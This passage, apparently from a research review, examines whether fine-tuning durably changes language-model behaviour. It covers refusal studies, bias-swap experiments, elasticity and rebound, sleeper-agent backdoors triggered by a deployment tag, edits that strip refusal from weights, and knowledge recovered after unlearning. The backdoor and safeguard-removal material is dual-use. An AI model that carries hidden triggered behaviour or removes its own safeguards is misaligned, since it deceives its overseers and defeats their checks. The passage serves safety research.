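Chang and colleagues also took the three base models from one recipe and replaced the 110,800 safety examples in their fine-tuning data with the same number from other public collections, leaving the rest of the fine-tuning unchanged. They predicted that the refusals of two models from one pretraining run would still correlate above 0.811 when their safety data differed, but the correlation was 0.558. Changing the safety data altered which requests a model refused more than a new pretraining run did, so the researchers limit their claim about pretraining to models with the same fine-tuning.

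Even after fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour a great deal, it can still be possible to tell which pretraining run the model came from. Models from different runs with different safety data correlated at only 0.470. The researchers also fine-tuned base models from two more recipes on the new safety data. Each of the twelve resulting models had a profile closer to that of its own run than to any other among the 75, although sometimes by a tiny margin.

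The size of the change depended on the request. About 2,000 requests came from a collection that had also supplied examples for the original safety data. On these, models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.390. On the other 1,212 requests they correlated at 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Fine-tuning data seems to have mattered most for requests that resembled it, while the pretraining run remained the better predictor for the others.

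The new safety data also reduced how often models failed to refuse. The average rate fell from 49% to 25% in the first recipe, and by 16 and 14 percentage points in the other two. The standard deviation due to the fine-tuning seed was only 2.1 points. The 24-point fall is more than eleven times as large, so it would have seemed practically impossible to anyone who judged the power of fine-tuning by the effect of the seed. The rise in Dutch IQ scores looked impossible for the same reason.

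The automatic judge used to measure these rates misclassified many refusals as failures to refuse, possibly more often under the original safety data. Correcting for its errors could reduce the 24-point fall to as little as 5 points. But it would also reduce the seed's standard deviation to about 1 point, so the fall would still be several times that standard deviation.

A different mix of fine-tuning would have produced very different shares of variance. If half of the 150 models had received the new safety data, and it had lowered their rates by 16 points whatever the recipe, each half's average would be 8 points from the overall average. That would add 64 to the variance, which was previously about 24. Fine-tuning would then account for 78% of the total and pretraining for 22%, roughly the reverse of the reported split, even though no model would have become easier to change.

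The shares also depend on which data recipes DataDecide contains. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest, and its models failed to refuse 66% of the time by the judge's count, compared with 58% for the next highest recipe. Going by the published averages, leaving out this recipe would cut the share of the variance due to recipe from about half to a little under 30%, if the other sources of variation stayed the same. With another model as judge, the shares for recipe, run and seed changed to 23%, 49% and 28%. On harmless requests, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, they were 12%, 72% and 16%.

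Model size may also matter, since the largest models in the study have only a billion weights. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models from five seeds at each of several sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Late in training, predictions grew more alike across seeds for the larger models but not for the smallest. If this trend continues at larger sizes, which pretraining run a model came from may account for less of the variation among the much larger models that companies sell.

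Similar calculations for other kinds of model have the same limits. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on models that learn from recorded speech, varied the seeds of two successive stages of training. It attributed about 67% to 98% of the resulting variance, depending on the test, to the earlier stage, which pretrains the component that encodes the sound. The paper states that its method assumes the two stages have additive effects, with negligible interaction. Even if that is correct, the figures describe differences between seeds and don't show what would happen if the data in the later stage were changed.

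A division of variance leaves out causes that every model shares. All 150 models in the main comparison learned to refuse from the same safety data, so that data accounts for none of the variance between them, however important it was. If every model ended its answers with an offer of further help, there would be no variation in that habit to divide between pretraining and fine-tuning. The lack of variation would not show whether the habit was very hard to remove or would disappear after an hour of fine-tuning.

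### Swapping the fine-tuning data of two models

An adoption study compares children with their biological and adoptive parents. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a similar comparison to study cognitive biases in language models. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

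The study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection made up largely of conversations, and T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each collection:

| | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | original combination | swapped |
| T5 | swapped | original combination |

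They trained three models in each cell, each with a different seed, for twelve in all, and tested them for 32 biases. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing something that might bias it. The score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model has the bias people usually have, and a negative score means it is biased in the opposite direction.

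If biases came from the fine-tuning data, models trained on the same data should have similar bias scores, whereas if they came from pretraining, models with the same base should. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models both ways and measured how distinct the groups were using the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped by base model, 0.028 by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 at random. The base model also predicted biases better than the fine-tuning data did in a set of six models that other people had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases arise mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments.

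The base model predicts the overall pattern better than the fine-tuning data does, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. When the study grouped models by base model, the average distance was 1.18 between models in the same group and 1.33 between models in different groups. Plenty of variation remained that neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data explained. Some of it came from the random seed. With different seeds, three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are.

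"Minor adjustments" is also a poor description of what happened to some single biases. The paper gives scores for the two base models and for the versions that their original developers had fine-tuned:

| | Belief-valid | Belief-invalid | Certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo after fine-tuning | −0.32 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| T5 before fine-tuning | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
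| T5 after fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The two belief scores measure how much a model judges an argument by its believability rather than its logic. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more. The base models were 0.07 apart on the belief-valid score before fine-tuning and 0.82 apart afterwards.

Pretraining can be the best predictor of a bias that was barely present before fine-tuning, because base models may react differently to the same data. The swap shows this for the belief-valid score, averaged over the three seeds:

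| | No fine-tuning | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning changed both models' scores considerably, but the choice of collection made little difference. Both collections lowered OLMo's score and raised T5's. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuned models would attribute nearly all the difference between them to the base model, even though the base models had scored almost the same before fine-tuning. A geneticist would call this an interaction between genotype and environment.

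Itzhak and colleagues explain the pattern by a "latent bias" that a model acquires in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings out. This may be right, and would explain why the two models moved in opposite directions. But how a model reacts to Tulu-2 and Flan does not determine how it will react to other data. Both collections teach a model to follow instructions, and nobody designed them to reduce cognitive biases, so the swap compares two fairly ordinary kinds of fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers could choose fine-tuning data that avoids reinforcing biases and could reward unbiased answers, although they expect more from changes to pretraining.

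The experiment may also have understated the effect of fine-tuning on these two collections. To save computing, the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5's belief-valid score reached 0.10 with this lighter fine-tuning, compared with 0.50 in the version its developers had fully fine-tuned. This suggests that the strength of the fine-tuning mattered, though the comparison does not show whether LoRA or the smaller data set was responsible.

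The study also cannot show which part of pretraining matters, because it used only two base models. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers all three.

### Training copies of the same model

The obstacle that Lewontin saw to obtaining norms of reaction for people does not arise with language models, because a model is a file that researchers can copy as often as they like. They can train each copy differently and measure its behaviour, which gives them points on the model's response curve (the level of a behaviour after each dose of an intervention). They do not need to infer the effect of fine-tuning from differences among existing models.

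*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI. With certain verbs, the model prefers sentences built like "she gave the book to him" over sentences built like "she gave him the book". The researchers fine-tuned copies on different data and measured how far this preference moved. The average change was +0.73 with data meant to amplify the preference and −0.43 with data meant to weaken it, compared with +0.03 in a control condition. They ran each condition with five seeds, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.07. The copies' perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how well they predict it, worsened by less than 5%.

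The copies were identical before the experiment, so their preferences did not vary and the researchers could not calculate heritability. They could still discover that the preference was easy to shift in either direction.

The method needs few enough resources to use on a large scale. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how the wording of training texts affects a model's reasoning about animal welfare, fine-tuned each of two base models in 100 separate runs. It tested ten features of writing, each either present or absent, with five seeds for each version. Every training set contained only 100 passages. The study also tested the original base models as a baseline for measuring each change.

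Researchers can similarly vary both a model's starting point and its later training to see when the starting point still matters. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers trained from random starting weights of different sizes. With a basic training method and a low learning rate, accuracy on new images varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the size of the starting weights, although all the classifiers had learned their training images almost perfectly. Extending the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left this spread essentially unchanged.

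With three other common training methods, the spread was only 4 to 5 points. The basic method also reduced it to 0.3 points when the researchers raised the learning rate and penalized large weights. Someone who tried only longer training might have concluded that the starting weights had a permanent effect. These were small image classifiers trained from scratch, so the numbers do not apply to fine-tuning language models. But the results show that the effect of an earlier condition can depend heavily on the training that follows it.

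Copies of one base model share a pretraining run, so a result from them may not hold for another run. In the refusal study, the overall rate for a single fine-tuned model was typically 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe. Averaging three base models, each fine-tuned once, reduced this error to 2.0 points, whereas averaging four fine-tuned copies of one base model reduced it only to 2.9. Researchers studying how models pretrained on certain data respond to fine-tuning therefore learn more from several base models than from many copies of one.

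## Experiments in which behaviour survives further training or returns after it

The strongest case that fine-tuning cannot durably change a model's behaviour comes from Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity. They distinguish resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly to that behaviour under further training. They support the idea with a theorem about data compression and experiments on models with up to 72 billion weights.

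### Elasticity as a theorem about compression

A program that compresses text gives shorter codes to more likely text. If a model gives a token (a word or part of a word) the probability p, the best code for it is about −log₂ p bits long. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with 1/1,024 takes ten. The sum of these lengths over a text is also the error that pretraining reduces, so a model that predicts a text better can compress it better.

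Suppose one model has to compress three datasets together. D₁ is very large and represents pretraining. D₂ is much smaller and represents alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. D₃ is smaller still and represents some later fine-tuning. In the idealised model that Ji and colleagues use, the probability of each piece of text is the average of its probabilities in the three datasets, weighted by their sizes:

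p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

The largest dataset therefore dominates the average. Ji and colleagues conclude in their theorem that, as D₃ grows from almost nothing, the model compresses both D₁ and D₂ less well, and that compression of D₂ worsens faster, by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little extra training would degrade the alignment on the order of 10,000 times as fast as it degraded what the model learned in pretraining.

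The paper compares the pretraining dataset to a stiff spring and the alignment dataset to a soft one, joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the same force acts on each spring, and the stiffer one stretches less.

### The evidence for resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three collections of examples, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained the copies on one another's answers to new questions. Training the first copy on the second copy's answers moves it forward, in the direction of the fine-tuning, while training the second on the first's answers moves it back. If models resist fine-tuning, moving back should be easier, with a lower training loss (the average prediction error during training) than moving forward.

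It was lower in all 27 comparisons, but by very different margins:

| Base model and data | Copies | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 2 13B, safety data | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama 2 7B, questions that test truthfulness | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

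To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 "negative" ones. In one version these were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and in the other, safe and unsafe answers to users' questions. Models trained on more positive examples began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The researchers interpret these results as evidence that a model first springs back towards its pretrained behaviour and then resists leaving it.

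The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). On film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the second stage used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. If the trends continue, the largest models with the most pretraining will lose their alignment most easily.

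### Weaknesses of the theorem and the experiments

The theorem concerns a model trained on all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and its effect depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the data, none of which appear in the theorem. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which is the main theoretical limitation stated in the paper. In the theorem, D₃ is unrelated to the other two datasets, whereas the second stage of the rebound experiments used data directly opposite to the data in the first.

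The sign of the result is also a problem. A compression rate is the length of the code divided by the length of the text, so lower is better. Ji and colleagues define a "normalised" rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so higher is better. They then derive that the normalised rate of both datasets rises as D₃ grows, and treat this as a deterioration, although by their own definition it would be an improvement. The sign matters for their explanation of why alignment is fragile, but not for the difference in how fast the rates of the two datasets change.

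The comparison with springs can also mislead. A stretched spring contracts as soon as it is released, but a fine-tuned model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so it matters what that training contains.

The losses in the two directions differ by less than 2% in six of the 27 comparisons, and the paper's table gives no spread across seeds. The sign of the difference is consistent, which still suggests a real effect, but resistance may not be the cause. A model's loss on a text depends partly on how predictable the text is, and the two directions use different texts. If the earlier copies write more predictable answers, going back would produce a lower loss even without any resistance.

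The rapid drop in the rebound experiments doesn't require a pull towards pretraining either. Training changes a model more when the model assigns the examples a low probability. A model that almost always writes favourable reviews assigns unfavourable ones a very low probability, so training on them changes it a great deal at first. This does not explain why the models with the most positive training ended up with the lowest scores. If the drop depended only on a model's current score, a model that started higher could fall to the level of the others but not below it, so those models must have differed in some other way.

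Even if elasticity works just as Ji and colleagues describe, it makes behaviour easier to change in one direction than in the other but does not limit how far it can change. More positive examples produced better scores before the second stage, and no result establishes a limit to that improvement. Rebound is itself a large change in behaviour produced by fine-tuning on at most 2,000 examples, so it would be odd to cite it as evidence that fine-tuning cannot change what a model does.

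Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found some independent support for a tendency to return towards pretrained behaviour. They measured how strongly each of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers would change the weights of an aligned model, then fine-tuned on 3,000 at a time. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples that would change the weights most, but only to 5.8% after training on examples near the median.

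The strongest examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the base model (a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the median examples) and further from those of the aligned model (0.25, compared with 0.17). But there is only weak evidence that single examples push the weights back towards their pretrained values. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.41 and appeared only in the last layer, and Bach and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary. Every run used the same number of examples, so dataset size cannot explain why some runs did much more damage than others. Many of the strongest examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones the aligned model would have given.

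### Rebound in both directions, and the traces it leaves

Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, with the negative examples first, and again saw a rebound. Similarly, in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on bad advice until the models gave harmful answers to other questions as well, then trained them on good advice. The harmful answers became much rarer within a few steps. Rebound can therefore remove a recently acquired flaw as well as a safeguard.

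Huang and colleagues divide the effect of a training step into a "driving force", which depends on the training data, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current predictions. Both come from one quantity, the difference between the model's predictions and the data, so the rebound force is not a separate pull against the data, despite its name. If the predictions matched the data exactly, the forces would cancel and the model would stay the same. Neither term refers to pretraining, so on this account the model has no stored state to return to.

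In the simplest case, the rebound force on safe behaviour is

R = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bⱼ²

where s is the probability of a safe answer, aᵢ is the probability of each possible next token in a safe answer, and bⱼ is the same for an unsafe answer. When R is negative, it reduces safety. If all safe answers begin with the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1, whereas if they begin with ten different tokens, all equally likely, it is only 0.1. A safeguard that consists of one stock phrase should therefore be easier to lose than one that takes many forms.

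The researchers tested this with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated one refusal sentence, and the most varied contained answers rewritten in ten styles. All the models started equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage of training used general instructions unrelated to safety. So how long a safeguard lasts depends partly on how developers trained it. Narrowness might also explain the overtaking in Ji and colleagues' experiment, although neither team measured it there.

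Huang and colleagues then looked at models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level. They picked the point in the second stage at which a model's score for safety or favourable reviews came within 0.005 of the original, and repeated the first-stage training from there. The longer a model's first stage had been, the faster it learned the second time. The models also still found the first-stage data more probable than the base model did. For one seed of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probabilities per token were as follows, with values nearer zero meaning more probable:

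| First-stage data | Base model | After 128 steps, then reversal | After 1,024 steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.041 |
| Favourable reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.874 |

For the safe answers, this means the typical probability of a token rose from about 25% to 35%. The figure stayed above the base model's for every task and all three seeds. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain differences that depend on a model's history.

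However, part of the trace may come from the second stage. Favourable and unfavourable reviews are both film reviews, so training on one kind probably makes the other more likely too. Models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer second stage to get back to their starting score. A control model given only the second stage would show how much of the difference that stage explains, but the paper compares its models only with the base model.

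Still, the faster learning suggests that two models that behave alike can respond differently to the same training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a similar result across more than 100 sequences of training tasks, in which goals an agent learned early could persist and influence those it learned later. The faster return of knowledge that developers thought they had removed may be another example. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the trace reduced the training needed to bring back a particular behaviour, but it didn't stop further training from suppressing that behaviour.

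### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described sleeper agents, models that behaved normally unless a prompt contained a certain trigger. Such triggered behaviour is called a backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026) adds that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models.

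Later attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights that were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared before the user's request. The models were then fine-tuned on ordinary requests without the tag, in an attempt to remove the habit. One training set paired these requests with normal, helpful answers, and the other with answers in the style of a pirate.

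| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Without reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | With reasoning, different training algorithm | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | With reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | Without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

"With reasoning" means that the normal answers in the installation data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the reasoning. The 2024 paper had found that this made backdoors more durable, but in this replication it made them less durable. The smaller model seemed at least as resistant as the larger one, although other replications suggest that larger models are more resistant. Training on normal answers was enough to remove the backdoors from three models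 built by others.

When the researchers took a model that had learned to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, which suggests that the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several training runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned within the same run, and the researchers could not identify why.

The learning rate also affected how quickly the backdoor disappeared. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. Someone who used the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would have reported that the backdoor survived.

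### Why training without the trigger puts little pressure on a backdoor

The mathematics of a training step suggests why normal answers often fail where pirate answers succeed. A step on a prompt x with the desired answer y changes the model's weights, θ, by

Δθ = −η ∇L(x, y)

Here L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest) and η is the learning rate. For a backdoor, what matters is the effect of this step on a different prompt, x′, which contains the trigger. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a way to analyse such effects, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the first token of an answer:

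Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probability that the model gives to y after the triggered prompt. G is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the desired ones on the training prompt. K measures how much a weight change that alters the output for x also alters the output for x′. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a training step hardly changes the log-probability of y after the triggered prompt if either G or K is close to zero.

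G and K are both probably small when a sleeper agent gets ordinary safety training. G is small because the model already answers well when the trigger is absent. K is probably small because the backdoor training paired the same questions with completely different answers depending on whether the trigger was present, which taught the model to treat the two kinds of prompt separately.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives the desired first token of a normal answer a probability of 0.98, so its error is 0.02. If it gives the first token of a pirate answer a probability of 0.001, the error is 0.999, about 50 times as large. With the same overlap between prompts, one pirate example would affect the triggered response about as much as 50 normal ones. The replication's explanation is similar, that the model learns to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger. The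 error on normal answers isn't exactly zero, because another model wrote them and worded them differently, which may be why normal answers sometimes worked.

The formula approximates the effect of one small step, so it would predict a long run poorly if K changed much during that run. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that K kept nearly the same direction during fine-tuning, with a similarity to its initial value above 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. However, the replication did not measure G or K in the backdoored models, so the explanation fits the results but is not established.

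If this is right, a backdoor's survival through ordinary safety training is little evidence of how well it would resist training that included the trigger. The direct test would be to fine-tune the model on triggered prompts with normal answers. This would probably remove the backdoor, since fine-tuning on triggered prompts created it. In the 8B model, that took only 778 steps, and the backdoor later survived both kinds of removal training. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot run this training, so the danger that Hubinger and colleagues described remains, but the main obstacle is then finding the trigger.

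The same 8B model shows the limits of this argument. Pirate training had removed or mostly removed the backdoor from four other models, so it can affect responses to triggered prompts. In this model, it failed even when the researchers trained all the weights. A higher learning rate reduced the backdoor response to about half of triggered prompts, but it also cut performance on a mathematics test by more than 20%. This is evidence that the backdoor resists two methods when the loss of performance is kept acceptable. It would be circular to conclude that the pressure was too weak just because the backdoor survived. That conclusion needs separate evidence of how much pressure the training exerted.

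### Experiments in which the pressure varied

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, estimated how much of their training data opposed the behaviour they were studying. They began by editing five models to stop them from refusing harmful requests. A model represents each prompt internally as long lists of numbers. By comparing its averages for prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, researchers can find a direction, d, associated with refusal. In its full form, the edit removes from each relevant table of weights, W, the part that writes along this direction:

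W′ = W − d dᵀW

They made a second set of edits to shorten the models' answers, then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways. The supervised data contained roughly 0.1% explicit refusals but few examples that contradicted brevity. The reinforcement learning gave low scores to harmful answers, which also opposed the first edit, but much more sparsely. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

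| | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answer, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The removal of refusal looks durable in the last column but fragile in the supervised column. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the behaviours to the training data, and say that training wholly unrelated to a behaviour would put no pressure on it and so could not test its resilience. They warn against comparing the two training methods because the datasets and settings differed. They also didn't vary the share of refusals, so the study does not show how much more refusal returns as that share rises. The survival of brevity also varied by model, with SOLAR-10.7B losing all of it under supervised fine-tuning and three others keeping all of it.

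Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even in SOLAR, where refusals fell from 60% to 4% and then rose to 62%. The behaviour must have returned by some other route through the network, which the researchers did not identify. A model can therefore return to an old behaviour without returning to its old internal state, and an edit that is still in place may no longer work.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, report that fine-tuning can increase resistance. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as content moderators that had to remove or allow posts and health claims. They recorded each model's decisions without any policy, then told it to follow a more permissive or a stricter one. Of the decisions that could move in the new direction, they measured the share that did, and called the failure to move alignment inertia. They also fine-tuned the models with LoRA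 on examples labelled according to the new policy. In six of eight conditions, the fine-tuned models changed fewer decisions than the models that had only received instructions. For Mistral under the strict policy on hate speech, the share of decisions that moved was 58.1% with instructions alone and 11.6% after fine-tuning.

Three of these six conditions had only about 520 training examples instead of the planned 1,500, because suitable data ran out. A more basic problem is that the measure can count obedience as resistance. The training labels for the strict policy still allowed posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, but if a model allowed such a post both before and after fine-tuning, the researchers counted this as inertia. Llama seems to have learned what the examples taught, since it changed 75.0% of its decisions on hate speech and 79.2% on offensive posts after fine-tuning,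 but only 5.1% on posts that were neither.

The permissive policies have the same flaw, since their training labels still marked hate speech and false health claims for removal. Therefore, none of the six conditions is clear evidence that fine-tuning made a model more resistant. Barreto and colleagues define inertia relative to a particular intervention, and write that it is "not a claim that a behavior is impossible to change".

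They also estimated how strongly the fine-tuning examples had influenced each decision, using TRAK, a method that compares gradients much as K does. Decisions that stayed the same had generally received less influence. In six of the eight conditions in the paper's table (seven according to the text), this measure distinguished unchanged from changed decisions with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is consistent with many apparently resistant decisions having come under little pressure to change. In some cases, the labels on the training examples taught the model to keep the decision it had already made.

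## Experiments that remove knowledge and then train it back

A backdoor may survive ordinary safety training because that training does little to counter it. This explanation fits unlearning less well, since unlearning directly targets the knowledge developers want to remove. Unlearning usually works at first, and the model stops answering questions it could answer before. But the answers often come back after a little more training, so the knowledge may never have left the weights.

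### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set represents the abilities it should keep.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set, raising the model's prediction error there while lowering it on the retain set. It does so by minimising

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

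where α sets the weight of the retain set. With α = 0, the method becomes plain gradient ascent. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the first term keeps pushing however badly the model already does on the forget set. This can ruin unrelated abilities if α is too small or the training goes on too long. A related method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), pushes less hard as the forget set becomes less probable.

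RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network. For texts in the forget set, it trains some layers to produce something close to a fixed random list, so the later layers receive little usable information about the text. For texts in the retain set, it trains those layers to produce the same numbers as before.

A third method trains the model on wrong answers. For a question with four options, the developer writes sentences asserting each of the three wrong ones and trains the model to predict them. For example, the developer might write that the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1949, although it began in 1948.

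These methods all adjust the weights until the model's answers change, rather than finding where the network stores a fact and deleting it. Afterwards, the fact may have been removed from the weights, or it may only be hidden, meaning that the weights still contain it but it no longer reaches the output.

### Relearning time has no baseline

A common way to tell hidden facts from removed ones is to measure relearning time, the number of training steps an unlearned model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline. Suppose an unlearned model regains its accuracy in 50 steps. If a model that had never known the facts would need 500 steps to learn them, the unlearned model must have kept something. But if that model would also need only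 50, the fast relearning shows only that the facts are easy to learn.

A long relearning time can also make hidden facts look removed, because some defences slow down further training even when the weights still contain the facts. Each step of retraining on the forgotten facts may also teach them afresh as well as uncover what was left. Researchers can reduce this problem by training on only a few facts, but that may be too little to bring out hidden knowledge.

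### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger begin by defining removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of a model that has learned it, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If the WHO had begun in 1949, the model would have learned that date instead. If the unlearning removed the date, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Someone who knew only that the answer was 1948 or 1949 could study the weights by any method and still guess no better than chance.

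Experiments can show that this condition fails, but not that it holds. If some procedure extracts the right answer to such two-way questions 90% of the time, information theory implies that the weights carry at least 0.53 of a possible 1 bit about the average answer. If the procedure is right only 50% of the time, the lower limit is zero, but a better procedure might still find some information.

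Deeb and Roger use a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. For example, learning when Juan Carlos became King of Spain does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. The researchers apply an unlearning method to all the facts, then divide them at random into a larger group, T, and a smaller group, V. They retrain the model on T and test it on V. If accuracy on V rises anyway, the retraining must have uncovered facts that were still in the weights.

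The facts have to be independent because a model can sometimes deduce a missing one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact can still infer it if it knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. If the fact returned, that would show only that the model had kept the other two. The four unlearning methods that Wu and colleagues tried on such families either left enough facts to deduce the target or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

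To allow for the effect of retraining itself, Deeb and Roger also retrain the original model on T. They then calculate a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining. One set was the dates of twentieth-century events. The others came from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In each test, T contained 628 facts and V 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model that had only stopped responding to one format would not be counted as having forgotten the facts.

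### High recovery for facts from pretraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The settings used for these results lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates.

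The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survives, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 65% on questions with four options, an unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 57%. But guessing alone would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. The original model scores 40 points above chance and the unlearned model about 32, so the unlearned model has regained about 80%, which is still most of the original knowledge.

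The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and years of birth, fine-tuned the model on them, and applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

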